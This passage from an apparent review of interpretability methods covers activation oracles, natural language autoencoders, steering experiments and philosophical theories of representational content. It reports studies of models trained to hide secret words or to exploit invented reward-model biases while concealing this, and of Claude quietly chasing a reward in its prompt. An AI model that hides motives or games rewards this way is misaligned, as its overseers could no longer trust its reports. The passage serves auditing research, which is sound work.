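The second control tests whether a decoder could have recovered the input. Li and colleagues trained a separate model to rebuild the input text from Llama's activations, then gave the rebuilt text and the question to an ordinary model. The ordinary model also answered about 64 percent of the questions correctly, averaged over the six kinds of fact. The activations therefore contained enough of the input for a decoder to answer by recovering the text.

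The first two controls show only that the decoders would have scored about the same if they had done so, not that they did. For the third control, Li and colleagues ensured that the target network and the decoder had different information. When the decoder had information that the target network lacked, it often used that information to answer, wrongly attributing a belief to the target network.

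This mistake is especially hard to notice with an NLA, because its verbalizer usually contains the same knowledge as the network it was copied from. If both associate the United States with the dollar, the translation will look right whether or not "dollar" was in the activation.

### Secrets planted by training

Researchers can rule out the prompt and the decoder's training as sources of a correct translation by planting in the model a secret that appears in neither. Karvonen and colleagues ran such tests with activation oracles, which they trained on ordinary models and then applied to modified copies.

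The oracle is itself a copy of the ordinary model with a small set of additional trained weights. If *r* is the oracle's own activation at one of the placeholders in its prompt, after its second layer, and *h* is the activation to be translated, the oracle continues with

*r′* = *r* + ‖*r*‖ · *h*/‖*h*‖

This adds the direction of *h* at the same length as *r*, so activations from different layers arrive at a comparable size. Karvonen and colleagues trained the oracle on about a million examples of three kinds:

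- **Questions about system prompts**, such as "What is the assistant's tone?" These came from *LatentQA*, a paper by Alexander Pan, Lijie Chen and Jacob Steinhardt that introduced this way of training decoders.
- **Yes-or-no questions** adapted from seven classification datasets, for instance on whether a statement is true.
- **Missing text**, where the oracle has to predict up to 20 tokens that came just before or after the activations. Any text can supply these examples, without labels.

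None of the activations came from a model with a secret. For an 8-billion-parameter model, training took only ten hours on one H100 GPU.

The main test used twenty versions of Gemma-2-9B, each trained to give hints about one secret word without ever writing it. The oracle named the word 21 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for the best earlier method that looked inside the model. In another test, a version of Llama-3.3-70B followed instructions written in its prompt in base64, a standard encoding, and was trained not to reveal them. The oracle identified the instruction 59 percent of the time, compared with 52 percent for the best earlier method that looked inside the model.

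The oracle's score of 21 percent on the secret-word test is good evidence that it used the activations. The word was not in the prompt, and the oracle came from a model that had never learned it. Without the activations, the oracle would receive the same question for all twenty words, so it could be right at most 5 percent of the time on average. The base64 test is less conclusive, because an oracle that recovered the prompt from the activations could have decoded the instruction on its own.

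### When an oracle is sure of itself

If an oracle is right one time in five, an auditor needs to know which answers to believe. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) compared ways to measure an oracle's confidence on the secret-word task, with four oracles and 6,000 questions for each method. In one method, the researchers asked the oracle to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. In another, called forced choice, they measured the probability the oracle assigned to each of the twenty possible words and took the most probable one, rather than letting the oracle write an answer.

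In the table, "separation" is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A measure that is no better than chance scores 0.5.

| Oracle | Correct, free answer | Correct, forced choice | Separation, stated confidence | Separation, forced choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 41% | 65% | 0.52 | 0.94 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 23% | 53% | 0.40 | 0.94 |
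| Gemma-2-9B | 22% | 59% | 0.50 | 0.92 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 43% | 55% | 0.53 | 0.96 |

The oracles' stated confidence was not a useful guide to whether they were right. The Gemma-2-9B oracle wrote "100" almost every time, and the Qwen3.6-27B oracle was on average more confident when it was wrong than when it was right.

In nearly all its wrong free answers, the oracle named none of the twenty words and instead wrote "secret", "password" or nothing. In a forced choice with the same activations, it found the right word in a third to a half of these cases. The oracle had therefore often picked up the word without writing it, so a fact's absence from a translation is weak evidence that the activation doesn't contain it.

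An auditor looking for an unknown objective can't use forced choice, because it requires a list of possible answers. Torrielli and colleagues recommend asking the same question twenty times, with some randomness, and using the share of answers that agree as the measure of confidence. In one pair of examples where the word was "blue", the oracle stated 100 percent confidence in both a right and a wrong answer, but agreement was 75 percent for the right one and 10 percent for the wrong one. Across the four oracles, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 6 to 18 percentage points when confidence was measured by agreement, and 56 to 78 points when the oracles stated it.

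Agreement measures how consistently the oracle answers. It indicates correctness here because wrong answers vary more than right ones. That might not be true for a decoder with a consistent bias, such as always describing a network as helpful.

### Blind spots that training creates

Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) found in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* that training an oracle on a suspect network's own activations can make the oracle worse at reading that network, though an auditor might reasonably expect it to become a specialist. They trained versions of Qwen3-8B to hide one of five words, such as "leaf" or "moon", and then trained oracles on each version's activations.

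For versions that gave hints and had been trained only on the word game, an oracle trained on the ordinary model named the secret 94 percent of the time. The rate was 71 percent for oracles trained on a version with a different secret and 35 percent for an oracle trained on a version with the same secret. Every oracle did worse on versions trained to refuse questions about the secret, and the differences between oracles were smaller.

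Each oracle failed on the word hidden by the network it was trained on. When a network was hiding both "leaf" and "moon", an oracle trained on a "leaf" network gave "leaf" a low probability and "moon" a much higher one, and an oracle trained on a "moon" network did the reverse. Probes could still detect the missing word inside the oracle. The probability of the missing word recovered most when Bersia and Gaintseva removed the effects of oracle training from layers 18 to 23.

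A likely explanation is that the hidden word was present in the activations throughout training, but the training questions never concerned it, so the oracle could ignore it and still answer them equally well. If so, an oracle could also miss any other property that a suspect network represents all the time, perhaps including a persistent goal. An auditor who has an earlier version of the network could train a second oracle on that version and compare the two oracles' answers. The study covered only one model and five words, so it is unclear how common this failure is.

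### Auditing a deliberately misaligned model

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried a harder test than finding a single secret word, using a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that Anthropic had trained to have a hidden motive. Its training data included documents about an invented Oxford study of reward models, which score a model's answers during training. The study listed 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes with chocolate and lower scores to advice to see a doctor. Further training taught Haiku to exploit 47 of these biases and conceal that it was doing so.

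An auditing agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 then had to find the root cause. It succeeded only if it established that the model knew about these biases as a documented phenomenon, not just that the model puts chocolate in recipes. Depending on the run, the agent could talk to the model, search its training data or use an NLA trained on ordinary text that did not mention the study.

According to Anthropic, agents with an NLA but no access to the training data found the root cause 12 to 15 percent of the time. In a typical success, the agent got the model to write a recipe with chocolate in it, translated activations from across the answer, and found a phrase such as "known reward model biases". NLAs also helped agents that could search all the training data, but not agents that could search only the documents from the first stage of training, because those agents found the invented study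 almost at once by searching for "reward model". NLAs did not significantly increase the number of odd behaviours the agents discovered.

This shows that NLA translations can lead an auditor to a hidden fact. But because the success rate is low, a failed audit is only weak evidence that nothing is hidden. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a model has such a motive, and the agent never reports a motive that isn't there. One failed run would lower that chance only to about 46 percent.

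The test also has the problem that Li and colleagues identified. The verbalizer started as a copy of the misaligned model, so its weights already contained the invented study. A mention of reward models could therefore have come from those weights. Such a mention would not have misled this agent, because the audited model's weights contained the same information, but it would not show that the activation contained the idea.

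Two details suggest that memory is not the whole explanation. The mentions were most frequent at the token that opens the assistant's turn, and NLAs trained at a later layer often named individual biases but did not mention reward models. If memory alone produced the mentions, they should not depend so much on where the activation came from. A more direct check would be to start the verbalizer from the ordinary Haiku 3.5, which had never encountered the study, and see whether the translations still mentioned the study.

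## Changing the activation to test what it does

When researchers plant a secret in a network, they know what a decoder should find. They have no such answer for a network in ordinary use, but they can change one of its activations and observe how the output changes. If the activation plays the role described in its translation, changing it should change the output in the way that role implies.

### What an intervention can show

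Šekrst and Geld take their standard for a good test from an experiment on Claude Haiku 3.5. Asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the model seemed to identify Texas first and then answer "Austin". When researchers suppressed the pattern for Texas and inserted the one for California, the model answered "Sacramento" instead.

The result is convincing because the prediction was precise. "Sacramento" is hard to get by accident, whereas almost any damage to a network can cause a wrong answer, so a wrong answer after deleting the Texas pattern would have shown little. The test was also fairly independent of the method that suggested "Texas", because the patterns came from a substitute model that researchers trained to imitate Claude, but Claude itself gave the new answer.

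Failed interventions are harder to interpret. In *From Correlation to Cause*, Munigety (2026) had GPT-2 small complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a book to" and found patterns in the activations that responded strongly to single names. Removing one of these patterns made the network less inclined to choose the corresponding name, so the network was using it. Yet when Munigety removed fifteen of them at once, the network still preferred the right name on 98 percent of the prompts, evidently because other parts of the activation held the same information. A translation can therefore be right about what a state does even if the network produces the same output without that state.

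### Steering with an edited translation

With an NLA, a researcher can write the change to an activation in English. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues do this as follows:

1. Run the target network on a prompt and take the activation *h* at one token.
2. Have the verbalizer write a text *z* from *h*.
3. Edit the claim in question, which gives a second text *z′*.
4. Have the reconstructor turn both texts into activations, and take the difference Δ = R(*z′*) − R(*z*).
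5. Run the network on the prompt again, and at the same token and layer replace *h* with

*h* + α‖*h*‖ · Δ/‖Δ‖

6. Let the network continue, and check whether its output has changed as the edit predicts.

Taking the difference cancels any errors that the two reconstructions share, and the result is added to the original activation instead of replacing it. The number α sets the length of the added vector relative to the activation, so at α = 0.5 it is half as long. Because the formula divides by ‖Δ‖, an edit that barely changes the reconstruction produces a vector of the same length as an edit that changes it a great deal, so it helps to compare the effect with that of a random vector of that length.

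The researchers first tried this on the rabbit couplet. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude Opus 4.6 continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The NLA text for the line break between the two lines already mentioned a rabbit, which suggested that Claude had planned the rhyme. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" throughout this text, then steered at the line break only. One of the new lines was "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse".

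The steering worked about half the time. At α = 0.5 and above, "rabbit" disappeared, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, in roughly equal numbers. But fewer than 80 percent of the lines ended in either word, and some were barely coherent.

The researchers also tried replacing the whole activation with the one rebuilt from the edited text. This had no effect on Opus 4.6, but on Haiku 3.5 it consistently produced "mouse". The Haiku NLA was trained at the layer where earlier work had located the planning, so the Opus NLA may have been trained at a layer where the plan has less influence. The plan in Opus could also be spread over several tokens, or the reconstruction could be too inaccurate.

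Steering can detect whether the verbalizer and reconstructor give words private meanings, which a reconstruction score can't. If they had used "mouse" to mean something else, the edit would have pushed Claude towards that other thing. Claude wrote about mice, so the reconstructor, at least, uses "mouse" in its ordinary sense.

The result is weaker evidence that the verbalizer was right about "rabbit". If it had wrongly written "elephant", the researchers would have changed "elephant" to "mouse", the reconstructor would still have produced a change towards "mouse", and Claude might well have dropped "rabbit" anyway. A good control would start from a deliberately false text and make the same edit. If that changed the rhyme equally often, the success of the original edit would be little evidence that the original translation was correct.

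### Four readings of "rabbit"

Even if "rabbit" belongs in the translation, the state at the line break could represent the animal, the word, the sound the next line has to end with, or an instruction to end the line that way. Any two of these readings predict different results for at least one intervention.

| Readings | A test that would separate them | Has anyone run it? |
|---|---|---|
| Animal or word | Edit "rabbit" to "bunny", another word for much the same animal | Apparently not |
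| Animal or sound | Suppress "rabbit" and see whether "habit", which sounds alike, becomes rarer too | Yes, on Haiku 3.5 |
| Word or sound | Steer from one word to another that rhymes with it | Yes, on two Gemma models |
| Animal or instruction | Copy the state into a prompt that asks for the name of any animal | Apparently not |
| Word or instruction | Steer towards a new word and see whether it appears only at the end of the line | Only incidentally, on Opus 4.6 |
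| Sound or instruction | Copy the state into a request for prose, where only an instruction should still fix the ending | Apparently not, though related evidence exists |

*What's the Plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) describes what happened when researchers suppressed the patterns for "rabbit" in Haiku 3.5. The model ended the line with "habit" much more often, as in "His hunger was a powerful habit". A pattern that represented only the shared sound would have supported both words equally, so the suppressed patterns were specific to "rabbit", but they could have represented either the word or the animal. When researchers added the "rabbit" pattern while Haiku was writing a couplet about rain, the line ended with a timid hare, which is weak evidence that the pattern represented the animal.

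Sound seems to matter more in smaller models. Maar and colleagues tested 23 open models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters. For each of ten rhymes, they had Claude write lines ending in it and averaged each model's activations at the end of 85 of them. To steer from "-ing" to "-ight", they subtracted the "-ing" average from the "-ight" average, multiplied the difference by 1.5 and added the result to the model's activations at a single token. The lines covered many subjects and ended in different words, so averaging should mostly remove the particular words and leave the rhyme.

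In most of the models, steered lines had the new rhyme about as often as unsteered lines had the right one. For example, after a line ending in "wing", Gemma-2-9B normally wrote that true joy would "sing", but with steering it wrote of something "bathed in a golden light".

To separate the word from its sound, the researchers steered two Gemma models between "night" and "light". They built the vectors from opening lines that strongly suggested one word or the other, then tested them on a line ending in "tight". If the state held only the rhyme, steering should have had no effect. Steering changed the probability of the intended word by at most 20 percent in Gemma-2-9B and at most 50 percent in the larger Gemma-3-27B, which suggests that the larger model had begun to plan particular words. However, only a handful of opening lines were suggestive enough to use, so a poor vector might explain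 the weak effect in the smaller model. The test also can't separate a word from its meaning, because "night" and "light" differ in both.

An instruction about how to end the line should control where the word appears as well as which word it is. One odd line from the steered Opus 4.6, "that of a mouse in a house of a cat", contains both planted words but ends with neither. This fits a push towards certain words better than an instruction about the ending. A single garbled line is weak evidence, though, and most of the successful lines fit both explanations.

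The state influences how a line approaches its ending. Maar and colleagues deleted the first line of each couplet and the last word of the second, then had the model supply a new last word. Even without a first line to rhyme with, the model chose a word with the intended rhyme more often than chance, so the remaining words in the second line had made that rhyme more likely. Lines written under steering led to the new rhyme about as reliably as ordinary lines led to theirs.

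This preparation doesn't require the activation to be an instruction, because other parts of the network may control when a stored sound is used. In four couplets that Maar and colleagues examined in Gemma-2-9B, two attention heads, components that copy information from earlier tokens, accounted for 59 to 93 percent of the effect of steering. The heads attended to the end of the first line throughout the second, but they affected the next word mainly near the end of the second line. "The next line should rhyme with 'night'" could fairly describe the whole process even if the activation contains only the sound.

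The readings are also compatible, since one activation could represent both a sound and an animal. Different models could represent them in different proportions, so a translation that is right for Claude might describe a more specific plan than Gemma has.

### From "rewarded" to "penalized"

In the couplet experiment, the researchers put the same word into the text that they hoped to see in the output. The edit might simply have made Claude more likely to write "mouse", whatever it was planning. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues avoided this problem in a second experiment.

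A user asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number between 0 and 100. The system prompt contained a short piece of code that gave a reward of 0.2 for even numbers and nothing for odd ones. Without the code, Claude always gave an odd number. With it, Claude almost always gave an even number, such as 42, and never mentioned the reward. The reward did appear in the NLA texts, which described Claude as weighing both odd and even answers.

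The researchers chose the ">" that closes the code, because the reward was prominent in the translations there. They changed five texts for that token to say that even numbers were penalized, averaged the resulting vectors, and added the average at that token only. They repeated this ten times with newly written texts. Claude gave odd numbers more often with these vectors than with a random one, and every answer was still a number.

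This is stronger evidence than the couplet because the output doesn't repeat the edit. A push towards the word "penalized" would at most make Claude write about penalties. To get from "even numbers are penalized" to an odd answer, the network has to use that information to choose a number.

The experiment still doesn't show whether Claude believed even numbers were penalized or just lost track of the reward. The user had asked for an odd number, so Claude would give one in either case. A random vector is only a partial control, because it is unlikely to erase the reward specifically. A better test would have the user ask for any number. Claude should then give a mixture of odd and even numbers if the steering only erased the reward, but nearly all odd numbers if it made Claude believe even ones were penalized.

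The set-up was also fragile. Small changes to the prompt altered how often Claude gave even numbers, and the researchers could not reproduce the behaviour through Anthropic's public interface.

Šekrst and Geld accept that the state affects Claude's choice but question Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' suggestion that it is a belief. The added vector carries the content of the edit, so Claude may respond as it would if told in the prompt that even numbers are penalized. The state could be a belief about the reward, a record of the task's instructions or a disposition towards certain outputs, and the same steering would affect each in the same direction.

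The best reply begins with the fact that the researchers intervened at the closing ">". A language model reads from left to right, so at that point Claude had seen the reward code but not the user's request, and it could not yet have formed a disposition to answer that request with an even number. Claude also gave even numbers more often when the researchers raised the reward in the prompt, whereas a plain instruction to give even numbers would contain no amount to raise. But this effect of raising the reward shows only that Claude's behaviour depends on the reward, not that the state at the ">" represents it as a reward.

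Changing Claude's goal could show whether the steered state works as a belief or as an instruction. If the prompt told Claude to earn as little reward as possible, and the researchers again steered towards "even numbers are penalized", Claude should choose even numbers if the state works as a belief about rewards, and odd numbers if it works as an instruction to avoid even ones. Nobody appears to have run this test. If Claude chose even numbers, the state would count as a belief in Chalmers's generalized sense, which doesn't require a mind. The weaker reading, that the state is an instruction, is still enough for an auditor who only wants to know whether the reward influenced the answer.

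### A hint that the translations left out

Researchers can also change the input. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one conversation that ended in Russian, the NLA texts mentioned Russian before the user had mentioned vodka. To check that vodka was not the cause, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replaced "vodka" with "champagne", and Claude still answered in Russian. They later found training examples in which the prompt had been translated into English but the answer had not.

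In October 2026, Denamganaï changed the input to test whether readers of NLA texts can tell what caused an answer. Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge. They answered with a single letter and no written reasoning. Each model answered every question once without a hint and once with each of four hints: a professor's opinion, data attached to the question, a leaked grading function, and an answer obtained through unauthorized access.

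On one question whose right answer was A, Qwen chose B without a hint. When the prompt said that a Stanford professor favoured D, Qwen chose D, so the hint had changed the answer. In a control prompt, the professor favoured B, and Qwen chose B as before. In both transcripts, Qwen chooses the letter named in the hint. Only the run without a hint shows which hint changed the answer, and no reader saw that run.

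Readers had to choose between two explanations of the answer, that the hint had caused it or that it was the model's own. They could do well without learning anything about the model, because a hint that changed the answer always pointed to a wrong option, while the model's own answer was usually right. Someone who knew the subject could therefore choose the first explanation whenever the hint was wrong. For Qwen, this shortcut alone gave a gain of 57 percent. Denamganaï removed the shortcut by separately scoring the prompts in which the hint was wrong.

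For comparison, he trained a probe to separate the two kinds of prompt using the activation just before the answer. The probe's score is the chance that it ranks a prompt where the hint changed the answer higher than a control prompt, so guessing gives 0.5.

| | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| Probe's score, MMLU | 0.73 | 0.87 |
| Probe's score, WMDP | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| Largest gain from reading translations | 8% | At most 8% |
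| Translations that mention the hint | 0 of 465 | 0 of 630 |

The probe scored 0.84, though with a wide margin of error, on the MMLU questions that Qwen got wrong even without a hint. Knowing the right answers is no help on those questions, so it doesn't explain the probe's success.

The translations described the question, its topic and the fact that the model was about to answer. Readers could hardly tell which of the four hints the prompt contained. A language model reading Qwen's translations gained nothing on the main question once the shortcut was gone. The same reader gained 17 percent from Qwen's transcripts, which stopped before the answer. It may have done this by judging how persuasive each hint was. It gained only 4 percent from Gemma's transcripts.

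Text from the logit lens or an activation oracle was no more useful, with gains of at most 5 percent, though the oracle again received only a general request to describe the text.

Denamganaï tested only one token position, which he chose because the probe worked best there for Qwen. Translations of the hint's own tokens might well have mentioned the hint, just as the NLA text at the end of the reward code mentioned the reward. Such a mention would show that the model had represented the hint, but not that the hint had changed the model's answer.

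The probe could also have learned to detect only that a hint disagreed with the model's own choice, not whether the model followed the hint. Every hint that changed the answer disagreed with that choice, and every control hint agreed with it. Adding prompts in which the model kept its own choice despite a contrary hint would show which the probe detects.

The labels are also limited because the run without a hint shows whether the answer depended on the hint, but not how the network reached it. If Qwen answers B with or without the professor's support, the hint didn't change the answer, but Qwen may still have copied the letter from the professor when the hint was there.

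Steering could test whether the network uses the information the probe detects. Researchers could take a prompt where the hint changed the answer, push the activation along the probe's direction towards the controls, and check whether the model goes back to the answer it gave without the hint.

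## Whether the mechanism singles out one reading

Experiments like these change a few activations in a few prompts. But even if researchers knew every weight in a network and the result of every possible intervention on it, more than one translation might fit. Such complete knowledge is less far-fetched for artificial networks than for brains. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) point out in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* that only computing time limits what researchers can observe and change in an artificial network.

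### Rotating the activations

The numbers in a network can change while their meaning stays the same. For example, a layer might hold two numbers, (1, 0) when the network has identified a spider and (0, 1) when it has identified an ant. The next layer calculates the number of legs by multiplying these numbers by the weights 8 and 6 and adding the results. If we rotate every activation 90 degrees anticlockwise and change the weights to −6 and 8, the next layer still gives 8 for a spider and 6 for an ant.

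| Animal | Original activation | Legs with weights (8, 6) | Rotated activation | Legs with weights (−6, 8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spider | (1, 0) | 8 | (0, 1) | 8 |
| Ant | (0, 1) | 6 | (−1, 0) | 6 |

In general, if *h* is the activation, W the next layer's weights and Q a rotation, then

(WQ⁻¹)(Q*h*) = W*h*

The new weights undo the rotation, so the network gives the same output for every input. This works wherever the network uses an activation only by multiplying it by weights. Where it applies a non-linear function to each number in the activation separately, most rotations would change the result, although swapping two numbers along with their weights would not.

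A decoder trained on the original network would translate (0, 1) as "ant" when the rotated network had identified a spider. But the state still arises from prompts about spiders and still leads to the answer 8, so anyone who undoes the rotation or retrains the decoder gets "spider" back. The rotation changes which numbers carry the content but not the content, so the result is two networks with the same translation. This differs from Quine's proxy functions, which produce two translations of a single speaker.

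The philosopher Paul Churchland hoped to answer Quine with a measure that rotation doesn't affect. Aarre Laakso and Gary Cottrell's measure compares the distances between all the representations in one network with those in another. Calvo Garzon replied in *A Connectionist Defence of the Inscrutability Thesis* (1999) that one network's concepts could still map onto another's in several ways. This is plainly true if the distances are symmetrical, as they might be for rock, paper and scissors.

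### Thousands of explanations for one small network

The next result is closer to Quine's claim because it concerns a single network. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux, Portet and colleagues trained a network to compute "exclusive or" (XOR), which is true when exactly one of two inputs is on. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons, each neuron holding one number of an activation. It was small enough that they could list every candidate explanation of certain kinds, and they searched in two ways.

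One search started with 85 circuits, which are parts of the network that still give the right answers when the rest is removed. For each circuit, the researchers looked for ways to read every neuron as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, that agreed with the neuron's activations. They found 45,543 readings in all, an average of 535.8 per circuit.

The other search began with two algorithms for XOR. The researchers swapped in activations from other inputs to look for groups of neurons that behaved like an algorithm's intermediate steps. Both algorithms matched the network perfectly, in a total of 159 ways.

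These explanations can differ in content. For example, a network could compute XOR by checking that at least one input is on but not both. It could also check whether the first is on without the second, or the second without the first. A neuron that means "at least one is on" under one explanation may mean something else under another.

Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number rose from 38 to 910,000 in the circuit search and from 8 to 3,700 in the algorithm search. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but only up to about four gates.

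A complete record of interventions would probably rule out some of these explanations. In an invented example, two neurons each hold the number of inputs that are on (0, 1 or 2). The network outputs a clear yes if their average is 1 and a clear no if it is 0 or 2. One can read the left neuron as "at least one is on" and the right one as "both are on", or swap the labels. Both readings predict the right answer for every ordinary input.

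If the left neuron is set to 1 and the right one to 0, the average is ½, halfway between no and yes. One labelling predicts a clear yes and the other a clear no, so both are wrong. The better description is that each neuron holds a count.

The circuit search also tested each circuit with the rest of the network removed. This shows that the circuit could do the task alone, but not that the intact network relies on it. The algorithm search is harder to dismiss because it used interventions and still found 159 perfect matches. Méloux and colleagues suggest a stricter standard, under which an explanation must account for all the network's states and give a causal reason for leaving any part out. They doubt that simplicity is enough to choose between explanations, since it seems arbitrary to reject a quite different explanation for having one extra node.

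### Finding any algorithm in almost any network

Researchers seldom find an algorithm's steps in separate neurons. They usually convert the activation into a new list of numbers first, using a reversible rule φ called an alignment map, and assign parts of the new list to the algorithm's variables. A test then goes as follows:

1. Convert the activations from two inputs, *h* and *h′*, into φ(*h*) and φ(*h′*).
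2. Replace the part of φ(*h*) that stands for one variable with the same part of φ(*h′*).
3. Convert the result back with φ⁻¹ and let the network continue.
4. Check whether the network's answer is the one the algorithm would give after the same swap.

The share of correct answers is the interchange intervention accuracy. Most researchers restrict φ to linear maps, such as rotations. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without any restriction, every algorithm for a task has a map that passes this test perfectly. Their theorem makes five assumptions:

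- Someone could number all the possible inputs one by one, as with texts.
- Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
- At every layer, each possible output has some activation that leads to it.
- The network is large enough to fit the algorithm's steps in the right order.
- The network gives the right answers.

The second and third assumptions matter most. If every input has its own activation, φ can recover the input and compute the algorithm's state at that point. If every output has an activation that leads to it, φ⁻¹ can select one that makes the network give the answer the algorithm requires. In effect, the map runs the algorithm and uses the network only to output the result.

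This is a problem for anyone looking for thoughts about a grader. Suppose an algorithm first works out which number of legs a grader would accept and then outputs that number. If it gives the same answers as Claude, and Claude meets the assumptions, then some unrestricted map picks out "what the grader would accept" in Claude's activations and predicts the results of the swaps perfectly. Such a map exists whether or not Claude considers graders, so its success is no evidence that Claude does.

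The theorem shows only that such a map exists, so Sutter and colleagues tried to train one. In their task, a language model completes sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". The candidate algorithm selects a name based on the order in which the names appear. The researchers reached 100 percent accuracy with a flexible non-linear map on models that still had random weights and could not do the task.

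For a model with 410 million parameters, an eight-layer map was nearly perfect throughout training, even though the model began to learn the task only around step 3,000. The accuracy of linear maps followed the model's much more closely and came close to perfect only once the model had finished training.

However, the flexible maps had low accuracy when the test sentences used names that had not appeared in their training data. They had apparently learned facts about particular names rather than a general way of reading the model.

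### Why prefer simple maps?

Geiger and colleagues accept that, in a minimal sense, a network implements every algorithm that can be mapped onto it, but they say that not all of these algorithms explain what the network does.

Their main example is a network that sees two pairs of objects and judges whether the pairs match, meaning that each pair contains two identical objects or each contains two different ones. A pair of unlike shapes matches a pair of unlike faces, for example. Nobody found the steps of the algorithm for this task in particular groups of neurons, but rotating a hidden layer was enough to reveal one variable for each pair. A rotation can't do much computing of its own, so its success is evidence about the network in a way that the success of an eight-layer map is not.

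One argument for linear maps is that a network's next layer starts by multiplying the activation by weights, so information in linear form is ready to use. This makes linear maps a sensible first choice but doesn't show that networks always store information that way. Geiger and colleagues cite small recurrent networks that use a vector's direction to store a symbol's identity and the vector's length to store the symbol's position in a sequence. As of 2025, they knew of no causal variable with a non-linear form in a trained large language model.

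A better argument is that simple maps tend to keep working on new inputs. Researchers who had located a model's variables with linear maps could predict how it would handle variants of a task, such as prices in Turkish lira instead of Canadian dollars. By this argument, how much we trust a map should depend on whether it works on new inputs, not on whether it is linear.

Sutter and colleagues also lean towards linear maps but admit that they can't formally justify the preference. Their linear maps sometimes scored higher on the task than the model did, so even these maps may have been computing part of the answer.

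No restriction on maps can settle the English wording either. A linear map leaves open whether the network represents spiders or undetached spider parts, as does the swap of "spider" for "ant". A map determines which activations count as alike, but choosing words for them requires a theory of content.

### Theories of content applied to one activation

In the experiment with odd and even numbers, Claude Opus 4.6 read a piece of code that rewarded even numbers. The activation at the end of that code could have any of these translations:

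- "Even numbers earn a reward."
- "Even numbers earn a reward, except that odd ones do among numbers too large for any prompt to describe."
- "The prompt says that even numbers earn a reward."
- "Give an even number."
- "The prompt writes the reward as a decimal."

The exception for huge numbers is absurd, but no number in a prompt could refute it. Asking Claude whether all even numbers earn a reward wouldn't settle the matter either, because a determined translator would reinterpret "all" as well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Properties* describes a famous similar case, Saul Kripke's "quus", which agrees with "plus" for sums below 57 and gives 5 for everything else.

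Lewis meant his appeal to natural properties to exclude such readings. If any collection of things counts as a property, there are too many properties for them to single anything out. The encyclopedia's *Supplement to David Lewis's Metaphysics* quotes his complaint that properties in this sense "carve reality at the joints—and everywhere else as well". He therefore distinguished a small number of natural properties from the rest in *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983). According to *Lewis on Reference and Eligibility*, a property is more natural the shorter its definition in terms of perfectly natural ones, and an interpretation must balance naturalness against fit with how people use their words.

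This excludes the exception for huge numbers, which lengthens the definition without improving the fit. It also counts against most proxy functions. But it does little to separate the other four translations, which all use ordinary concepts. Lewis takes the perfectly natural properties to be those of fundamental physics, and nobody could define "reward" or "prompt" in those terms to compare the lengths of the definitions.

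Philosophers also disagree about how much weight naturalness should bear. *The Role of Naturalness in Lewis's Theory of Meaning* argues that "use plus naturalness" is a fallible rule of thumb that readers have mistaken for Lewis's theory. Calvo Garzon offers a deviant theory that divides reference over parts of things, and argues that it is structurally as simple as the ordinary theory.

*Towards a Less Bullshit Model of Semantics*, an essay on how words can mean the same to different minds, proposes conditions that are easier to measure. It considers two agents who sort the same data into clusters and make the same predictions about new data. Each agent's clusters are approximately a function of the other's if, in both agents' models, an item's cluster explains all the connections between its features and can be identified even when any one feature is missing.

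The essay checks this on measurements of about 150 iris flowers. Two runs of a clustering program each produced labels with about 1.57 bits of uncertainty, and knowing a flower's label from one run reduced the uncertainty about its label from the other to 0.22 bits. A similar match between a person and a network would be good evidence that they divide the world in similar ways. But "even numbers earn a reward" and the version with the exception divide all the available data in the same way, so such a match would not distinguish between them.

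Other theories look at what a state does. Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposes that an activation represents a property of the input if it meets three conditions:

- **Information:** the activation carries information about the property, so that a probe can predict it on new inputs.
- **Use:** the network uses that information to perform its task.
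- **Misrepresentation:** the activation could, at least in principle, be wrong about the property.

The information condition rules out few readings. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) shows that, under a mild assumption, a language model's vectors contain as much information about a linguistic property as the sentence itself does. So Claude's activation may well contain the information that the reward is a decimal.

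The use condition can exclude that translation. Harding would test this by removing the information in every form that later layers might plausibly read, leaving everything else unchanged, and checking whether the network does worse. If Claude still chooses numbers as before, the decimal point did not affect its choices. The test requires deciding which probes can plausibly stand in for the later layers. Harding suggests linear probes no larger than necessary, but treats this as a provisional rule, so the problem of choosing a map remains.

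Her conditions can't separate two properties that always occur together. If Z₁ is "even numbers earn a reward" and Z₂ is "the prompt says that even numbers earn a reward", and both hold in exactly the same prompts, then

I(Z₁; *h*) = I(Z₂; *h*)

and removing the information about one removes the information about the other. To separate them, researchers could put a note before the code saying that nobody will ever run it. The prompt would still contain the rule, but there would be no reward. If Claude's activation and its choice of number both changed, that would favour the translation about the reward itself.

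The misrepresentation condition matters to auditors because, under a translation that fits a network perfectly, the network is never mistaken. Suppose Claude handles the reward correctly in every prompt except one with unusual formatting, where it acts as if odd numbers earned the reward. The translation "Even numbers earn a reward" implies that Claude misread that prompt. A longer translation could make an exception for the unusual formatting, and then Claude would never be wrong. Geiger and colleagues observe that calling such a case an error requires preferring the simpler translation, although it fits less exactly. They suggest that the simpler translation may predict new cases better.

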